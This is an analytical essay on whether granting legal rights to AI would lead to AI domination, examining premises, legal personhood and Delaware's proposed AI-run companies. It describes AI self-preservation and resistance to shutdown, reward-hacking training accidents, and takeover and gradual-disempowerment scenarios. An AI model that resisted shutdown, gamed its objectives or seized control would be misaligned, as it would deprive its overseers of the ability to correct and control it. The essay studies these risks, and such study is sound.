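# Would rights for AI lead to AI domination? Testing the assumptions about intelligence and power

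## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI rights are legal rights that a state would grant to artificial intelligence systems rather than to the people and companies that own or operate them. Many researchers, executives and legislators oppose the idea. The usual worry is about who pays when a machine does damage, but some opponents make a broader objection that if advanced AI systems get rights, they will end up dominating humans.

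Today, a company that uses an AI system to run a small software business owns the system, holds the bank account, signs the contracts with clients, and may delete the system whenever a better one comes along. If a legislature changed that, the system could own the account and the money in it, sign contracts in its own name, sue clients who do not pay, and go to court to refuse deletion. People who claim that AI rights would lead to AI domination have in mind a great many such systems, more capable than their human competitors, gathering property and influence until humans own little and have little say in decisions. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any right granted to AI would start this process.

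### Rights and persons

In the central case, a person has a legal right when someone else owes them a duty. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, gives the example of Maria, who owes money to Ali. Maria has a duty to pay, so Ali has a right to payment. Legal theorists disagree about what makes this a right. On the "will theory", Ali has the right because he controls Maria's duty and can demand the money or waive the debt. On the "interest theory", he has it because being paid is good for him. The disagreement hardly matters for Ali, but it might for an AI. A system that can competently demand or waive a payment seems a fair candidate for rights under the will theory, even if it feels nothing. Under the interest theory, someone would first have to show that things can go well or badly for the system.

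A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and lawyers have never confined the term to humans. Natural personhood is the status of humans, whose rights belong to them inherently and who are wronged by a state that ignores those rights. Juristic personhood is the status of companies, and states grant it because it is useful. Hoel and Aguirre trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on Church law, which by tradition gave lawyers the *persona ficta*, or fictional person. Under this idea, a monastery could hold certain rights, but because it had no soul, it held them in a different way from a human being. States have since widened the category considerably. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador among the entities with some legal personality, and he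 concludes that most legal systems could extend it to AI, though none has to.

Classifying an entity as a "natural" or "juristic" person explains why it has rights but doesn't settle which rights it has. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that these vary with the entity, although they usually include owning property and being able to sue and be sued. For the question of domination, which rights an AI has matters more than how the law classifies it. Hoel and Aguirre roughly sort rights into powers, such as voting and holding property, and protections, such as those against torture and arbitrary imprisonment. Most proposals to give AIs powers concern private law rights, which are the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. The protections at issue are basic negative rights, which are safeguards against the worst treatment, such as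 deletion or being made to suffer.

The law can grant an entity powers without protections, or the reverse. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who may own property and enter contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. Animals in most Western countries are in roughly the opposite position, because they have some legal protection from cruelty but cannot own anything. A legislature could likewise let the software business keep its bank account but allow the developer to delete the software, or it could forbid the deletion but not let the business hold any money.

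The sorting is rough, though. In Kurki's own scheme, owning property is among the *passive* parts of legal personhood, which even an infant has. An infant isn't competent to manage wealth but can still own it, because a guardian can look after it. An AI whose money sits with human trustees would own property in the same way, which is a much smaller grant than letting it spend the money as it sees fit. A right to refuse deletion is also hard to classify, because it looks like a protection but also takes a means of control away from humans.

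### From intelligence to power

The claim rests on an inference from the intelligence of AI systems to their power over humans, so its strength depends largely on what "intelligence" and "power" mean.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on what existing definitions had in common to propose that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts. The definition still has supporters, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that it was based on more than 70 earlier ones. It doesn't mention feeling. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also distinguishes intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel pain, pleasure or love. A system might therefore be very intelligent and feel nothing, so it could be dangerous without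 having any moral claim to protection. It is also possible for a system with little intelligence to have feelings and a moral claim to protection.

Power is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) separates power *to* do something from power *over* someone. Thomas Hobbes used the first sense when he described power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. The sociologist Max Weber used the second, describing power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance".

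Intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it is close to power as Hobbes defines it, since an ability to achieve goals is very nearly a means of getting what one wants. Domination, however, is a matter of power in Weber's sense, which requires getting one's way even when other people resist. Those people may control the money, the police and the electricity supply. An AI could achieve its goals across a wide range of environments and still fail when its owner decides to switch it off. The inference from "more intelligent" to "more powerful" therefore doesn't follow from the definitions. It rests on an assumption about how the world works, which could be true of some systems and settings and false of others.

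In this dispute, "domination" means a lasting state in which AIs, not humans, decide how the world goes. Feminist theorists often reserve the word for unjust power, but here it doesn't imply injustice, so AIs that ran everything kindly would still count as dominating.

People who fear domination usually add that the AIs will be misaligned, meaning that they will pursue goals the humans concerned do not want pursued. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect AI systems that match humans and can carry out long-term plans on their own to be misaligned by default. The software business would be misaligned if its developer had wanted satisfied clients but the system pursued only a higher account balance. Misalignment depends on a system's goals, not its strength, so a weak system can be badly misaligned and do little harm.

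Domination can come about in two ways. A takeover is domination reached by force, fraud or another unlawful seizure of control. Most older writing about AI catastrophe describes something like this, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) as examples in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Gradual disempowerment is domination reached without a seizure of control, as humans lose economic and political influence step by step.

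The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. Consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages disappear, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Humanity ends up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which humans stay rich in absolute terms while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks, from a harsher one in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. Even the milder version could amount to domination, and it might be hard to notice because growth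 figures would look excellent throughout.

A takeover breaks the law by definition, so rights could contribute to one only through what they gave an AI beforehand, such as money or immunity from being switched off. Gradual disempowerment can happen entirely through lawful purchases, contracts and lawsuits, which are the acts that private law rights permit.

### Why anyone would give AIs rights

The oldest motive for giving AI rights is that AI might have moral status. If an AI can suffer, people may owe it protection for its own sake, as many believe they owe animals.

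Another is legal convenience. States made companies legal persons so that a complicated organisation could sign contracts, hold assets and answer for its debts. Making AIs legal persons might similarly settle who is responsible when an AI acts in a way no human intended.

The newest and least expected motive for giving AIs rights is human safety. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should have economic rights because AIs that can trade with humans would have more to gain from peace than from conflict.

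The motives support different bundles of rights. Concern for suffering leads most naturally to basic negative rights, and convenience to the private law rights that companies have. The safety motive also leads Salib and Goldstein to private law rights, but Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suspect that peace with very capable systems might require full natural personhood. Someone can accept one motive and reject the rest, so some supporters of "AI rights" would disagree about nearly every clause of an actual bill.

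### A short history of the dispute

Solum traced the question of legal rights for AI to a 1972 footnote in which Christopher Stone, writing about legal rights for trees, wondered whether his analysis might also apply to computers. Solum's 1992 essay developed the idea through two thought experiments. In the first, a program helps a human trustee manage other people's money. Later, clients instruct the trustee to follow the program's investment advice, because trusts do worse when the human interferes. Finally, a client names the program as the trustee, with no human involved. In the second thought experiment, an AI claims individual rights under the US Constitution. Solum considered both cases theoretical at the time, because no existing program was capable enough to justify a court in examining the question.

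In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot named Sophia, which Chesterman classes as a publicity stunt. The same year the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to study several ways of handling damage by robots. Most were insurance schemes and compensation funds, but the last was a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the harm they caused. Members were thinking about liability, and their resolution also held that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. By contrast, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred AI personhood by statute, as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts.

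Salib and Goldstein first posted their article in 2024. That year Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hired its first researcher on "model welfare", the question whether AI systems have interests that deserve consideration. By 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was objecting to AI rights in the press, and in 2026 the dispute became more public. In June Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, while conceding that independent AI judgement carries real risks. In September Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, published an essay attacking Anthropic for speculating about Claude's consciousness. He was surprised by how many people replied that AI rights deserve serious thought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), and on 1 November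 he restated his opposition. Hoel and Aguirre released their paper a month later. In the post announcing it, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel predicted that people, companies and AIs themselves would push for personhood.

Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, names the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights among the organisations that have pressed for AI personhood for many years. Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark oppose it, as does the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs and Aguirre leads as president. Anthropic takes a position between the two sides and treats machine consciousness as an open question. Alexander and Simon are also in between, since they reject natural personhood for current systems but want the law ready for later ones. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites,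 77% of registered US voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

### What there is to judge

Opponents of AI rights often warn that rights would make AI more difficult to control. Alexander and Simon ask, "more difficult than what?" Without AI rights, companies would still build and own very capable systems, and the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain possible even if no AI ever owned any money. A danger that exists with or without rights is a reason to worry about AI, but it does not count against rights in particular. If Salib and Goldstein are correct, some rights might lower the danger.

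The phrase "rights for AI" covers both a ban on cruelty and a seat in parliament, so no one can assess all such rights together. A legislator, or anyone else judging the claim, has to ask whether domination would be more likely if the state granted particular rights to particular systems than if it withheld them.

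## Breaking the claim into premises

The plainest statement of the claim is the title of a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Aguirre, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. The argument from AI rights to a permanent loss of control has many steps, and opponents of AI rights don't all use the same ones.

### How opponents of AI rights argue

Some versions of the claim start with AIs acquiring wealth. *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a loophole in US company law that might let AIs acquire rights without a legislature voting to grant them. Someone sets up two limited liability companies, puts an AI system in charge of each, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws. That leaves two legal persons, each controlled solely by the other's software. If courts accepted this arrangement, the systems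 could own property, sue and hire lawyers.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, worried about what an AI-run company could do in the long run. Companies do not die, so it could keep earning indefinitely without dividing its fortune among heirs. In the US, companies can also give unlimited money to political groups, so it could back politicians who would appoint judges willing to widen its rights. He added that if AIs became more intelligent than people, they might hire and fire humans or challenge them for dominance.

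The Hill's *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), an opinion column, raises the same concern without the loophole. It argues that people worry too much about AIs escaping human control, when the real threat is that AIs will quietly collect property, contracts and financial assets until they become "an economic force that humans cannot easily challenge". The column gives the example of Uber, whose drivers take instructions from dispatching software and are easy to replace.

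Bengio's objection concerns humans' ability to shut AI down. In a *Science* article quoted at length in *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, he and his student Eric Elmoznino considered an AI that aims to preserve itself and foresees that humans may turn it off. They argued that it would naturally try to control humans or get rid of them. Humans might then need to shut down a whole class of systems, and a right to survival for those systems might leave little legal room to do so. Nuclear disarmament is hard enough, they wrote, even though nobody argues that the bombs have a right to stay in working order. Other protections could also weaken human control. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that political rights for AIs might forbid intrusive monitoring or deceptive tests, two of the ways developers check whether a system is safe.

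In an essay published in Mint, the last of three, Suleyman predicted that AIs with rights and enough freedom to act would compete with humans for computing power and demand more and more autonomy.

Hoel and Aguirre think it hardly matters which right comes first, because almost any right would help AIs win others. Hoel describes this as a ratchet. People find it easier to see AIs as persons than to see companies that way, and AIs can argue their own case. Some would therefore use whatever rights they had to press for full natural personhood, whether or not they deserved it. Hoel expects company law to provide a shortcut. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely on its own, and companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. The AI in charge could use all these rights. Hoel and Aguirre's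 remedies include keeping every system under human control.

The ratchet seems the weakest part of their case. Companies have pushed hard for more rights through their lawyers, yet they still can't vote in national elections, and laws against animal cruelty have not led legislatures to let animals own land. Rights do sometimes spread, as the history of companies shows, but legislators and judges have to extend them, and legislators can refuse. Hoel and Aguirre themselves count at least four US states that prohibit AI personhood.

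### The argument in full

None of these writers sets out everything that the conclusion depends on. Written out, the argument has eight premises:

1. The rights in question give AIs power they can actually use, such as money to spend or legal protection from shutdown.
2. AIs have goals that conflict with what humans want.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power, even when humans resist.
4. AIs act much faster than humans and can multiply by copying.
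5. AIs keep and reinvest what they gain, until they hold enough to outweigh humans.
6. Very superhuman systems are possible, and someone builds them.
7. Humans cannot take the rights back once they see the harm.
8. Domination is likelier with the rights than it would be without them.

The conclusion is that granting the rights would lead to AI domination. A "very superhuman" system is one that outperforms all human institutions combined, not just the best individual, at nearly every task that matters for power.

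The first seven premises describe what would happen in a world where AIs have rights. Only the eighth compares that world with one where they don't. A legislator who knew the eighth was true wouldn't need the others. But nobody can observe both worlds, so the first seven premises are the main reason anyone has to believe the eighth.

Companies have held money and signed contracts for centuries while humans still run the world, which casts doubt on the claim that giving AI such rights would lead to AI domination. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) answers that humans ultimately make a company's decisions, while a superintelligent system that owned property would exercise its own economic judgement. That answer works only where no human controls the AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that AIs run but humans own, and an owner has little reason to let the AI spend the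 company's assets on its own projects. So the power that a right gives an AI depends heavily on whether a human can overrule how the AI uses it.

Harari's answer to Milei in the *Financial Times* raised the question of whether humans could take the rights back. Milei's non-human corporation could have human shareholders but would not need any. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), Harari objected that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. He argued that no human would remain to answer for what went wrong, and that the threat of prison would not deter a machine. Milei replied that personhood would make AIs easier to govern, because the authorities could monitor them, fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

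States do have these powers over legal persons, as Milei says, and they use them on companies. But a government that drew most of its tax revenue from AI-owned firms might be less willing to use them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AIs with broad legal rights could help to develop legal rules that advance goals hostile to human interests, and those might include the rules for withdrawing rights. *How to Count AIs* notes, however, that humans would keep the vote, and with it the power to regulate. The kind of status probably matters too, because a state can repeal juristic personhood when it stops being useful, but would find it much harder to withdraw that status from AIs it had recognised as natural persons.

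Bengio's worry about shutdown is a narrower form of the same premise, which Alexander and Simon answer directly. They accept that AI persons, if there ever are any, would have a right to continued existence as fundamental as the human right to life. But courts routinely balance rights against one another. Alexander and Simon argue that under US law the human right to protection from catastrophic harm would justify a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation that matters for safety. Their off-switch is a reversible suspension that stores the system's current state and its weights, the numbers that training produces. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If their argument holds, a right to survive need not prevent humans from lawfully halting a dangerous system. However, suspending one system would not deal with the property it has built up or stop copies that are still running.

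### Three versions of the argument

AIs might come to dominate by seizing control, by gradually acquiring most of the economy, or by outnumbering humans. Each possibility depends on different premises.

| Premise | Takeover | Gradual economic loss | Sheer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rights give usable power | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Goals conflict | Needed, in a strong form | Needed, in a weak form | Needed, in a weak form |
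| 3. Intelligence brings power | Needed | Only the power to earn | Not needed |
| 4. Speed and copying | Helpful | Helpful | Copying needed, speed not |
| 5. Resources accumulate | Enough to prepare | Needed | Enough to run the copies |
| 6. Very superhuman systems | Needed for a reliable win | Not needed | Not needed |
| 7. No reversal | Only until the seizure | Needed | Needed |
| 8. Likelier than without rights | Needed | Needed | Needed |

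A takeover would require the most capability from AIs. Armies, police forces and electricity companies would all resist, so to be sure of winning, a system would have to outdo whole institutions, not just clever individuals. A less capable system could still try, and might succeed by luck.

Gradual economic loss does not require any AI system to outperform the best human in its field. Suppose the software business from the earlier example is no better than an average human firm but charges a tenth of the price. It gets the clients, and if it owns its bank account, it also keeps the fees and can spend them on running more systems like itself. If the same thing happens in accounting, design and law, people lose their incomes.

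Yampolskiy's example of an undying company supports the same point and requires even less intelligence, since the company could simply hold an index fund. A fund that earned 5% a year above inflation, and never spent or divided any of it, would grow about 130-fold in a century. An economy growing at 2% a year would grow about sevenfold, so the fund's share of it would rise roughly eighteen times. But universities and charitable foundations have long had much the same advantage and still own only a small part of the world's wealth. They spend money and sometimes invest it badly, and an AI might too.

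The sheer-numbers version depends on copying. Suleyman quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects that a few years after the first AIs with moral status appear, there will be so many that their combined interests outweigh those of all humans. Hoel gives the example of voting, where copies would soon outnumber human voters. The AIs need not be clever in either case, since ten billion mediocre ones would outnumber eight billion humans if a state counted each as a person.

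MacAskill's prediction could come true without AI domination. Humans who gave great weight to AI welfare would still be making the decisions, just as people who ban battery cages are not ruled by chickens. For AIs to decide how the world goes, their numbers would have to count in a decision procedure such as an election. The sheer-numbers version of the claim therefore requires rights that give AIs decision-making power, not only rights that protect them.

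The difference that rights make also varies between versions of the claim. It is clearest when the worry is that AIs will outnumber humans, because a state that does not recognise copies as persons has no reason to count them, however many there are. It is least clear for a takeover, since AIs willing to break the law can steal money and evade their owners without having any rights. Gradual economic loss falls in between. Companies could replace human workers just as fast with AIs that had no rights, but the profits would then go to human shareholders, whom a government could tax and who might support relatives.

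### Whether AIs' goals would conflict with human goals

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador deny that intelligent machines would want to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two evolved together in primates. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals but does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one, and AI systems never went through natural selection. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a strong drive for dominance. Orangutans are very intelligent, but the females do not seek dominance and the males only sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador suspected that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

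People who expect conflict can accept nearly all of this, because they think survival would be useful to AIs even without a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Money, information and computing power are also useful for almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Its best-known advocates are Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom, who did so in 2012 (Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

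Tarsney tries to make the thesis exact. He assumes an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value according to its own goals, and he represents ignorance about those goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose one choice leaves an AI able to reach any of *n* outcomes, and the alternative leaves it with a single outcome that is not among them. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, so it prefers the first choice with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). This probability is two in three when *n* is 2 and 99% when *n* is 99.

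If each choice kept two outcomes open, the odds would be even, and no one could predict the AI's choice without knowing what it wanted. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that makes it a convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations instrumental convergence predicts nothing. It predicts most for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

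The thesis applies easily to legal rights. An AI that may own money can do everything it could do without money, and more. An AI with goals would therefore probably use its rights, and would prefer not to lose them. Whether it would use them in ways that harm humans is a separate question.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, complains that writers on AI risk slide from the claim that power would be useful to most agents to the claim that most agents will pursue it. To conclude that the result would be catastrophic, they also have to assume that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. AIs might also have values that keep them from seizing power.

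Much of the evidence that AI systems might not pursue the goals people intend comes from accidents in training. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimising how many dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, while language models have a good grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

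That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a model that can explain in conversation why an action is wrong may still take it during a long task. Researchers at several organisations have seen models resist shutdown under difficult test conditions, although *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports no confirmed incidents outside controlled research. Tarsney, who defends part of the case for convergence, is unsure whether developers will find it hard to train such tendencies out, and much of the disagreement depends on that question.

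Thorstad's objection is strongest against the takeover version, which needs AIs that want power badly enough to seize it, and much weaker against the gradual version. Thorstad writes that he very much hopes to receive his monthly pay, and an AI with the same scruples would hope to be paid too. It would save and invest the money without stealing from anyone, and if enough AIs did the same, humans could still end up owning very little. Private law rights would make all of this legal, so respect for the law would not stop the AIs. The gradual version needs their goals to conflict with ours only in that they spend their money on something other than people.

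Suleyman's view of AI as a future rival fits awkwardly with his claim, in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, that AI agents have no innate preferences or underlying motivations and pursue goals that humans set. He could reply that a system can compete for chips and electricity whether or not it has any inner life. But if it competes only to achieve the goal its owner gave it, the rivalry is between the owner and everyone else.

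AIs might also dominate humans without meaning any harm. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, revives the bioethicist Nick Agar's argument that even a well-meaning power far beyond human understanding would still rule over humans. That would count as domination, but the argument doesn't quite remove the need for the premise about conflicting goals. Most people want some say in how they live, so AIs that shared all human goals would share that one too, and would presumably return the decisions to humans.

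### Two common errors

The more familiar error is to assume that being smarter means being more powerful. Suleyman calls it "a recipe for disaster" to grant rights to a system far more intelligent than humans, as though intelligence alone explained the disaster. Yampolskiy moves just as quickly from AIs that are more intelligent than people to AIs that hire and fire people. A physics professor may be much more intelligent than her landlord, but she still pays the rent because he owns the flat and a court would enforce the lease. LeCun and Zador observe that even among humans, those who seek power are rarely the smartest.

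Power doesn't require much intelligence either. In Yampolskiy's loophole, the software running the company could follow a few rules for trading shares, or decide at random, and the company would still have all the rights of a company.

The last premise is easier to overlook. Yampolskiy warns of AIs acting as judges, jailers and executioners, and of military robots that choose their own targets. A government could give all those jobs to machines it owns without granting the machines any rights. The Uber drivers in the column from The Hill already take orders from software that owns nothing. Bengio and Elmoznino fear that an AI could set out to control humans so that they could never switch it off, but it could do so whatever its legal status. Only their point about the law getting in the way of a shutdown concerns rights.

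Withholding rights might even increase the danger from AI. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* grants that a right to survival could interfere with safety, but adds that a misaligned system without one may be less likely to cooperate with humans. Salib and Goldstein go further. They expect humans and misaligned AIs to end up in strategic competition that could turn violent, and they argue that existing law, which gives AIs no rights, will increase that danger.

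## Specifying which rights are granted

The argument's first premise is that rights would give AIs power they can use. This is true of a right to own a bank account but hardly true of a ban on cruelty.

A legislator therefore has to judge the rights one at a time, which makes sense only if a legislature can grant one without the others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think it can. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve practical problems, and see no reason why an AI's bundle should match a human's. They suggest, for example, "sanctionability without suffrage", under which courts could punish an AI that had no vote. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, think legislators have less room to choose. In their view, an entity can't be both a juristic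 person and a natural person, and in most countries natural persons automatically get basic rights such as life, due process, free speech and freedom from slavery.

The two papers even disagree about whether maritime law treats a ship as a person. When a ship does damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues think the law makes the ship a person for this one purpose. Alexander and colleagues deny that the ship has any legal standing and regard the procedure as a way to reach the absent owner.

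The disagreement has little practical effect on juristic personhood, because a state that creates a legal status can decide which rights it includes. It would matter if a state ever recognised AIs as natural persons. Freedom from slavery would presumably mean that nobody could own an AI or take its earnings, so a legislator who meant only to ban cruelty would have granted much more than intended.

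Five rights cover most of what people have in mind. Suppose an AI held just one of them.

| Right, held alone | What the AI could newly do | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from harm | Nothing | Money, and any say in decisions |
| Continued existence | Outlast its owner's wish to delete it | Money to pay for hardware |
| Private law rights | Earn, save, hire and sue | Protection from deletion |
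| Control of a company | Use the company's money, contracts and political speech | Anything of its own |
| The vote | Help choose the people who write the law | Money, until it had enough votes to award itself some |

### Protection from harm

An AI with only this protection would not own or decide anything, like an animal protected by a cruelty law. The protection could lead to domination only if humans gave up their power because they came to think AIs deserved it.

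Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. An AI might be one because it could need fewer resources than a human body, it could think thousands of times faster and so fit more experience into a year, and its designers could give it stronger and longer-lasting pleasures than evolution gave us. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. On a simple utilitarian view, they write, humanity should then give such beings everything it has, even if humans die out as a result.

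No government is likely to go that far, but one might go part of the way out of ordinary fairness. Suppose a state spends $1 trillion a year on a basic income for 300 million people, or about $3,300 each. If 3 billion AIs qualify on the same terms, the payment falls to about $300. That is too little for a person to live on, though it might cover an AI's running costs.

An online critique, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that the paper conflates individual AIs that outweigh a human with large populations of AIs that outweigh humanity. The objection seems fair, and the distinction affects what a legislature could do. MacAskill's 2026 prediction that the interests of AIs will soon outweigh those of all humans could come true through large numbers alone, so a limit on how many AIs anyone may create would address it, but would not address a single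 AI with an enormous capacity for well-being.

But each step beyond the cruelty ban would take a separate decision, so a legislature could ban cruelty, exempt safety tests, and refuse to pay AIs anything. Shulman and Bostrom are attracted to a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They think humans might like this nearly as much as having everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. But humans would have to trust the AIs to keep the bargain.

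### Continued existence

A right to continued existence might oblige an AI system's owner to keep it running, or only to keep a copy of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The system can earn money or persuade people only while it is running, which requires chips and electricity.

A right to be kept running could lead to AIs gaining power because running them costs money. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic forces to pressure owners to erase obsolete digital minds very often, because the same hardware could run newer minds that earn more. If the law required owners to keep every system running, old systems would pile up, and neither owners nor taxpayers would want to pay for them. Letting the AIs earn money to cover their own costs would be an obvious solution, but it would mean granting them private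 law rights.

A right to storage alone would avoid nearly all of this, as would a rule requiring anyone who creates an AI to first post a bond for its upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans would adopt a similar rule for parents if people could produce a baby every few minutes. The right could also make it harder to shut down a dangerous system, although an off-switch that suspends a system without erasing it would remove much of that difficulty.

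### Private law rights

Ownership matters most among the rights to contract, own and sue, though people tend to discuss the three together. If the software business could sign contracts but own nothing, its fees would go to the developer, as they do today. Even the right to own property would change little while the developer still owned the system and could tell it what to do with the money.

With all three rights and no owner, the business could keep its fees and spend them on running more copies of itself. It could also hire people, including lawyers and lobbyists. If a client refused to pay, officers of the court would collect the debt. How rich AIs could get this way depends on growth rates and competition.

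Legislators could interrupt the process by putting an AI's money in the hands of human trustees, taxing it heavily, capping it, or forbidding AIs to own particular things, such as land, chip factories and newspapers. If Salib and Goldstein are right that AIs will keep the peace because they gain from trade, tight limits such as a low cap would give them less reason to do so.

Withholding private law rights also wouldn't necessarily stop AIs from having money to spend. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that someone has set up to pay its own server costs. Its owner dies, and the AI keeps running for years and then harms somebody, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. The researchers suggest giving such an AI a limited legal status so that a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software. This status would give humans a means of controlling the AI that they would otherwise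 lack.

### Control of a company

An AI that runs a company can use the company's rights without having any of its own. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might arrange this under existing US law, using a limited liability company (LLC) with no members, as an LLC's owners are called. The founder forms the LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, puts in some money, and resigns. The company then has no owner, but it is still a legal person and keeps its property and contracts. The pair of companies that own each other, which Yampolskiy describes, is a variation for places where the law dissolves a company that has no members.

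Whether the plan works is disputed. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company after a set period without members, so the founder's agreement would have to override that rule. A judge could easily refuse to allow this, on the ground that no legislature meant to create companies without people.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the plan seriously. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies without human controllers would make AI considerably more dangerous. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-run companies would be greatest. A program could also trade under a company's name to hide that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that any one government could enforce a ban. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, companies can move to another jurisdiction quickly, and jurisdictions compete to attract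 them.

That competition may have begun. Delaware, the legal home of more than 60% of Fortune 500 companies according to Delaware News, has drafted a law for AI-run companies, which it calls artificial intelligence companies or AICs. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will do business regardless of the law. They would rather this happen under supervision in the United States than offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay has an interest in the scheme because he runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it.

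The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026), is much more cautious than Bayern's plan. An AI agent would manage the company, which would have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business. The member would provide the capital and could take out profits, read every record, retrain the AI or close the company at will. A state committee would decide which companies to admit to a trial of up to 24 months, and officials could shut them down. Legislators could repeal the law at any time, and the repeal would apply to existing AICs. The AI would have about as much independence as a hired chief executive, but its position would be less secure.

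Two clauses of the draft bill would also block Bayern's routes for AICs. One would dissolve an AIC that lost its member, and the other would bar an AIC from being the member of another AIC. But the member could be an ordinary LLC, and the bill does not require a human to own that LLC. If zero-member LLCs are possible, one might qualify as an AIC's member, although the committee could reject it.

The bill also gives the AI less than its supporters have described. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the AI's direction. In the Delaware General Assembly's June draft, only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights.

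Lawyers have other doubts about the AIC. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, explains that under Delaware law an agent's signature binds a company only if the company gave the agent authority to sign, or led the other party to think it had. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would protect its owner from liability. He himself asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the Terminator films. He expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

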